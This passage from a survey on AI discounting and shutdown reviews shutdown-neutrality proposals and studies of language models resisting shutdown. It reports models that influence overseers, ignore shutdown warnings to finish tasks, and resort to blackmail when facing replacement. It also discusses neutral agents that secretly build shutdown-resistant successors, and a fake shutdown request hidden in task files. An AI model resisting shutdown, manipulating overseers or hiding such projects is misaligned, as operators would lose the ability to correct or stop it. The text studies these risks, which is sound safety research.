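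Cullen and colleagues also gave the language models 100 questions in which they could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer would bring higher expected reward but less oversight, while the alternative would bring more reward for a given run length. The default model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time.

This is a large reduction, but a neutral agent should have chosen the alternative every time. We would expect a rate of about 47% if the model had learned to choose with equal probability between options that resemble short and long runs. Whether POST leads to neutrality therefore still needs a direct test, and Cullen and colleagues plan one in environments where chance affects the length of a run. None of these experiments varied γ while holding everything else fixed, so the claim that designers can adjust patience separately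 rests mainly on the theory.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents perform much worse. If a short episode offers 1 coin and a long one offers 1,000, an agent that picks between them with equal probability collects about 500 on average, yet gets the maximum usefulness score of 1. The number of coins lost can grow without limit as the long episode offers more. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, but say that scoring agents by total coins would reward them for preferring longer episodes.

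Thorstad compares the agent to a person who reasons that they shouldn't pay tax because they will be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Thornley replies that the car's owner prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one, whereas a POST agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one.

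That answers the charge that the agent reasons badly, but its user may still lose out. In Thornley's own example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running on the next step, it earns another $100 either way. Working gives it a 99% chance of reaching that step, and stealing gives it a 1% chance. A neutral agent steals, because stealing pays $1 more whether or not the agent reaches the next step. Without discounting, the user expects about $100 if the agent works and $3 if it steals. The loss is larger for users who put more value on later results.

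Thornley replies that the operators can switch this agent off and retrain it to dislike stealing, which they couldn't do with an agent that resisted shutdown. This works for mistakes that operators notice and can undo, but is less helpful if a single reckless act does lasting damage.

The loss is also limited to cases where the agent itself would have to protect its running time. If a longer run is valuable, the operators can leave the agent on. A neutral robot can also still be careful in traffic. Thornley suggests measuring length up to when a shutdown signal arrives, so a robot hit by a car and one that crosses safely can count as running for the same length of time. In his example, the robot has four steps before the signal. Crossing at once gives it a 50% chance of earning 4 units and otherwise nothing, while waiting one step guarantees 3, so it waits.

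Under this definition, two lives in which the signal arrives at step 5 have the same length even if the agent obeys the signal in one and carries on in the other. POST therefore allows the agent to prefer carrying on, so designers would need another way to make it obey.

### Tiny chances of surviving a shutdown command

Rubi Hudson, whose *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a rival method, argues that Thornley's approach treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Suppose the command fails one time in a million. The agent can spend its last step either handing over its work, which is worth 1 unit whether or not the command succeeds, or preparing for another job, which is worth 10 units if the command fails and nothing if it succeeds.

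An ordinary agent hands over its work. A neutral agent that gives both run lengths equal weight scores handing over at 2 and preparing to keep running at 10, so it prepares, even though it will almost certainly be shut down. It won't sacrifice anything to make the shutdown command fail, but it may waste its last step or use it to do something harmful.

Thornley's method of weighting lengths partly solves the problem. The agent hands over its work if the longer life has less than one ninth the weight of the shorter one. But the agent in the investment example invests only if the longer life has more than half the weight of the shorter one, even with no discounting. A command could come at any step, so weights that depend only on length can't suit both an agent that has just received a command and one that expects to keep running. Lowering γ has the same drawback, because it makes the agent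 value later reward less in both situations.

### Successors that do resist

A neutral agent might build other agents that aren't neutral. In a forum reply, Thornley concedes that POST gives no guarantee against this. A POST agent will build another agent if doing so looks good enough given every possible length of its own run, and switching off the original then doesn't stop the new one.

He gives two reasons for thinking the danger is manageable. First, the easiest way for an agent to make another is to copy itself, and the copy would also be neutral. If it wanted a capable agent with different preferences, it would probably have to train one, and would then face the problem of getting that agent to do what it wants. Second, a neutral agent won't give up anything to hide its project just to avoid shutdown, so people would probably notice the project.

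The second reason is weaker if secrecy also protects the successor. Suppose people would dismantle any successor they found, even if they left the original running. Given that the original keeps running, a successor might make 10 paperclips if hidden and none if exposed. The agent then has a reason to hide its work that doesn't depend on extending its own life. Thornley expects that if an agent acts openly and isn't switched off, it would usually conclude that people are willing to cooperate. That may be true of many projects, but the agent could also conclude that people had decided to deal with the successor first.

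An agent can also arrange in advance for something else to resist shutdown on its behalf. In another of Thornley's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent's third step is worth $3 or nothing, and the agent can build a robot that will make shutdown less likely if the toss goes well. With the robot, a larger share of long lives include the $3, so their average value rises from 2.5 to about 3.3, while the value of short lives stays at 2. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it is free, even though it wouldn't pay to resist shutdown after seeing the result of the toss.

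If the two lengths have equal weight, a price of about $0.42 for the robot on the first step is enough to deter the agent. Thornley thinks such arrangements will usually be costly and that operators can make them costlier. But the price needed rises with the potential profit. If the third step could bring $300 instead of $3, the robot would have to cost about $42.

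## Time preference and shutdown in language models

The theory so far describes agents that choose actions by adding up discounted reward. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers use reward only in training, to adjust how likely the model is to write each token, and the discount factor γ is a setting in that adjustment. The trained model may have its own time preference, but we can't assume it matches γ.

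### What γ does in training

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, model training on problems with checkable answers as standard reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token. A special token ends the response, and a program then gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Without discounting (γ = 1), the expected return is the chance of a correct answer. Discounting isn't needed to keep the total reward finite, because each response has a length limit. According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), standard methods for training on human feedback have not used discounting.

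Here, a γ of 1 means only that reward isn't discounted across the tokens of one response. Nothing that happens after the response affects the reward. Discounting also applies per token, not per unit of calendar time. Suppose a user asks whether to take $100 now or $120 in a year. Either answer takes about the same number of tokens, and the model gets its reward when the response ends. Training with γ = 0.999 would discourage a long explanation, but it wouldn't favour the earlier payment.

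More generally, a model's goals may differ from the reward used to train it. Reward determines how training changes the network, but the network need not represent or pursue reward. As with the CoinRun agent, training on maths problems could fit several goals, such as giving correct answers, following instructions or getting high scores. On this view, γ can shape a model's habits, such as how long it reasons, without becoming the rate at which the model itself discounts later outcomes.

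The opposing argument is that training favours whatever earns reward, so a capable model that understands its training may come to aim at reward itself. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), a study of shutdown tests from Google DeepMind, makes a weaker version of the argument that doesn't require the model to care about reward. The commenter argues that developers will select models that perform well on long tasks. Planning and pursuing useful subgoals help with such tasks, so the commenter expects models to become less myopic whatever their final goals are.

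We can't infer a model's long-term patience from γ on either side's argument. If a model aimed at exactly the reward it was trained on, it would be patient until the end of the episode and indifferent to everything afterwards, like BoMAI. If it aims at something else, γ doesn't describe its goals. Concern for the distant future would have to come from another source, such as the human writing the model learned from, or from a goal that extends beyond its training episodes.

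### Training models to answer sooner

Some developers set γ below 1 because long reasoning is slow and expensive. Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer earns 0.82 after 200 reasoning tokens and 0.67 after 400. Without discounting, both earn 1. They didn't discount the separate reward for correct formatting, because discounting the whole response sometimes led the model to omit formatting that the checking program needed.

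If γ is close enough to 1, the best policy provably first maximizes accuracy and then, among equally accurate policies, uses the fewest steps to reach a correct answer. How close γ must be depends on the problem. For example, if a model can reason for 500 tokens and be right 95% of the time, or for 100 tokens and be right 90% of the time, it gets more discounted reward from the shorter reasoning when γ is below about 0.99986. At γ = 0.999, which would be very patient for the parcel robot, the model would give up accuracy for speed.

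The table gives some of their results.

| Model and test | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 218 | 170 | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 328 | 258 | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| Phi-4, Olympiad problems | 1,060 | 708 | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 1,264 | 800 | 14.0% | 19.3% |

Accuracy held up partly because Ayoub and colleagues chose the γ that gave the shortest answers among those that kept training accuracy at least as high as without discounting. When they varied γ for a smaller model, lower values reliably shortened its answers but could also make them less accurate. They also limited how quickly the model could change, because a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

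*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also reports that models trained with a low γ switched between approaches more often and quickly gave up on any that didn't seem to lead immediately to a correct answer. When each kind of reward had its own discount factor, a low one worked better for penalizing repetition and a higher one for rewarding correct answers. A single model can be trained with several discount factors at once, which makes it even less clear which of them, if any, would become its time preference.

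*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* suggests training one model with many discount factors, each paired with an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible". The model's patience would then depend on the user's instruction.

### Stopping and being stopped

A model that ends its response sooner isn't necessarily more willing to let someone else stop it. When it ends its own response, it submits an answer and can earn the reward, but if an operator cuts it off before it has answered, it earns nothing. The table shows the discounted reward that a model with a 90% chance of being right if it finishes would lose if an operator stopped it first.

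| γ | 1,000 tokens left | 10 tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.81 |

As in the 20-step project described earlier, impatience greatly reduces what a model loses by being shut down at the start of a task, but hardly changes what it loses by being shut down near the end. Training with discounted rewards could therefore produce a model that finishes tasks quickly and still resists interruption.

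Real models may not make this calculation. The maths problems used in training contain no shutdown requests, so this reward doesn't directly teach a model how to respond to one. Its response will depend on its other training and on how it interprets the request.

### Asking models about money

Offering a model choices between sooner and later rewards measures its time preference more directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model would value as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000 for a two-year delay, the model gave money two years away half the weight of money now.

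GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve, while constant discounting fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit tended to be better for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. But the main analysis left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so we can't use it to estimate how common a stable time preference is.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. A good hyperbolic fit doesn't establish this, because a hyperbolic curve can be steep or shallow. With a hyperbolic weight of 1/(1+kt), where t is in months, $1,000 in a year is worth about $455 now if k is 0.1 and $77 if k is 1. The shape of the curve also matters, because an agent that discounts hyperbolically may plan to comply with shutdown and later reverse that plan.

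Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire for people to measure how steeply language models discount future rewards. The models' discount rates (k) were 3 to 8 times lower than the human rate of about 0.013 per day. A reward loses half its value after about 77 days at the human rate, and after about 230 to 620 days at the models' rates. Asking models to reason step by step made a small model less patient and a larger one more patient.

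Studies disagree about how consistent such answers are. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum later. It covered four delays, from one month to five years, and repeated each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the repetitions. For 15 models, the answers were close to those of someone using a single interest rate, with reliability scores of at least 0.80 out of 1. Newer models tended to be more consistent.

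Other tests were less reassuring. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not follow the expected pattern of choosing a later payment more often when it is larger and less often when the wait is longer. *Artificial Finance* (2025) found that four models' answers implied a discount factor above 1, as if waiting made a reward more valuable. An agent that really had this preference might postpone a reward forever. The study treats these answers as a sign that the models did not reason coherently about time.

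Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could take a deadline into account. They offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some questions added a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. The small model they mainly studied still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial models chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time, and some of the smaller commercial models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. A model can therefore seem patient because it ignored when the money would arrive.

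Prompts can also change the answers. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt described a future-oriented person. In *EconEvals*, nearly all models could apply a user-supplied interest rate with at least 90% accuracy. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed a model's preference without any instruction, by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity. One setting multiplied the odds of the model favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. The discount factor used in training didn't change, so it can't explain these shifts.

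We also don't know how a model's choices about money relate to shutdown. The model won't spend the money, and it may be giving financial advice or imitating a typical person. Even if the measured preference applied to the model's own work, it would make little difference to a short task. At the human rate of discounting, a one-hour delay reduces a reward's value by only about 0.05%. A model that discounted eight times less steeply would value finishing an hour-long task almost exactly as much as one that discounted at the human rate.

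### Survival, task completion or unclear instructions?

Shutdown tests measure whether a model resists, but it might do so for several reasons. If it resists to gain future reward, it should still have a reason to resist after finishing its task, and a stronger reason to resist permanent deletion than a pause. If it resists only to complete the task, that reason should disappear once the task is done. If it resists because it is unclear which instruction matters more, a clearer instruction should change its behaviour.

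Thorstad summarizes a prominent test by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in which thirteen models solved a series of maths problems. Partway through, they received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with the task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. A conflict between two requests could easily explain the results for o3 and GPT-5. Grok 4's results suggest a stronger tendency to put the task first, though a forceful enough instruction nearly always overcame it.

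Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a similar setup to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. They used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if it accepted shutdown on its next action. Looking around first or trying to save its work counted as a failure. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
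| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The last two results are the strongest evidence against a motive based on future reward. Replacement should have given the model more to lose, but it complied every time. It also complied when the task was over, even though a preference for continuing to run would still have given it a reason to resist. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied fully in the last three conditions.

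These results don't rule out a weak preference for survival. If obeying a clear instruction matters more to a model than staying on, it will comply however much future reward it expects. The models may also have doubted that the threat was real. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Schlatter's team, at Palisade Research, also found that clearer prompts didn't eliminate resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the Palisade prompts and found them less effective than their own.

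In the discussion of the post, a critic objected that unclear instructions and the usual argument for resisting shutdown aren't competing explanations. A model that recognizes it must stay on to finish its task has made the inference that worries safety researchers, even if it follows an explicit order not to act on it. Operators can't list every harmful shortcut in a prompt. And if each new copy of a model makes the same inference about its current task, the model can act to preserve itself without any lasting desire to survive.

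One of the researchers replied that the source of a model's goal matters a great deal. If the goal comes from the prompt, operators can also use the prompt to give shutdown priority, but such an instruction may not work if training has given the model a lasting goal of its own. A model whose goal comes from the prompt has a reason to stay on for no longer than the assigned task lasts. The model's patience could have a much larger effect if it has a lasting goal, because its reason to stay on may never end.

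Another commenter cited *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of simulated offices whose results are harder to explain by task completion. Most models used blackmail when they faced replacement, even though they had no explicit goal and the new system would have the same aims. Some models' explanations cited the importance of self-preservation, while others expressed distrust of what the models had been told about their replacement. The researchers suspected a combination of causes, so the results are consistent with a survival motive but don't establish one.

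### Requests at different points in a task

*ShutdownMod* tested seven newer models on a wider range of work: software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and recorded conversations between developers and coding agents from SWE-chat. The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each source and inserted six kinds of shutdown request at ten points, for a total of 63,000 planned tests. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check whether the request carried a trusted operator's signature. Postponing, refusing or carrying on with the work counted as non-compliance.

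Non-compliance was rare, at 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. It was often much higher in separate runs where the models couldn't check a signature.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
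| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Doubt about who sent the request better explains why a signature check makes such a difference, which a desire for future reward wouldn't explain by itself. That doubt can be reasonable, because some models also stop when the wrong person tells them to. When the researchers hid a fake shutdown request in files or query results that the models read during a task, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, whereas Fable 5 stopped in one and Qwen in none.

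Doubt about the request's authority doesn't explain every case, however. In 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of them, it put the task ahead of stopping. In another 18.5%, it agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like confusion about the available actions than resistance.

Shutdown requests at different points in a task could in principle reveal something about an agent's discounting. If the agent is rewarded only on completion, its resistance should increase as it nears the end, most steeply if it is impatient. If it instead gets a steady reward for each step of a task with a fixed end, its resistance should fall.

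The results followed both patterns.

| Test | First tenth of the recording | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, all models | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Terminal-Bench, all models | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, Qwen | 21.6% | 2.9% |

The rise on SWE-bench is consistent with an agent that values completion, and later responses more often mentioned that the work was nearly finished. But a habit of finishing tasks would produce the same rise without any calculation of discounted reward. The models' explanations suggest that steady reward does not account for the fall on Terminal-Bench, although the fall resembles that pattern. Much of Qwen's decline came from fewer responses that called the request suspicious. On SWE-chat, the rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%.

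We can't estimate γ from these curves, because position in the recording doesn't measure how much work remained and a model's stated reason may not be its real one. The content of the request also affected resistance. Models were least likely to resist when told that the task had been cancelled, which is what we would expect if they cared mainly about the task. On SWE-bench, a warning that the token budget was almost used up produced the most non-compliance, and Kimi responded to one such warning by trying to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

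*ShutdownMod* measures only what a model does after it receives a shutdown request. A model that manipulated its operator into never making one would count as fully compliant. The tests also use goals supplied in the prompt, so they don't show how a model would behave if it had learned a conflicting goal in training.

### Measuring patience and shutdown together

None of the language-model studies described here varied discounting and measured the response to shutdown in the same experiment. *Utility Engineering* did measure both time preference and attitudes to correction. More capable models gave answers that fitted a hyperbolic discounting curve better, and they were more opposed to future changes in their values. But a better hyperbolic fit doesn't mean greater patience, and capable models differ from weaker ones in many other ways. The researchers also caution that stated opposition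 doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

To test this directly, researchers could train identical copies of one model on the same tasks with different values of γ, then send each copy authenticated shutdown requests. In one condition, the instructions would make clear whether shutdown took priority over the task. In another, they would leave some doubt. Because discounting shortens answers, researchers would need to compare the copies at the same number of tokens from completion, not at the same fraction of the answer. If the training discount had become a general time preference, the more heavily discounted copies should be easier to stop than the others early in a task but almost as hard to stop near the end. If those copies had only learned to write less, all the copies should respond to shutdown in about the same way at any given distance from completion.
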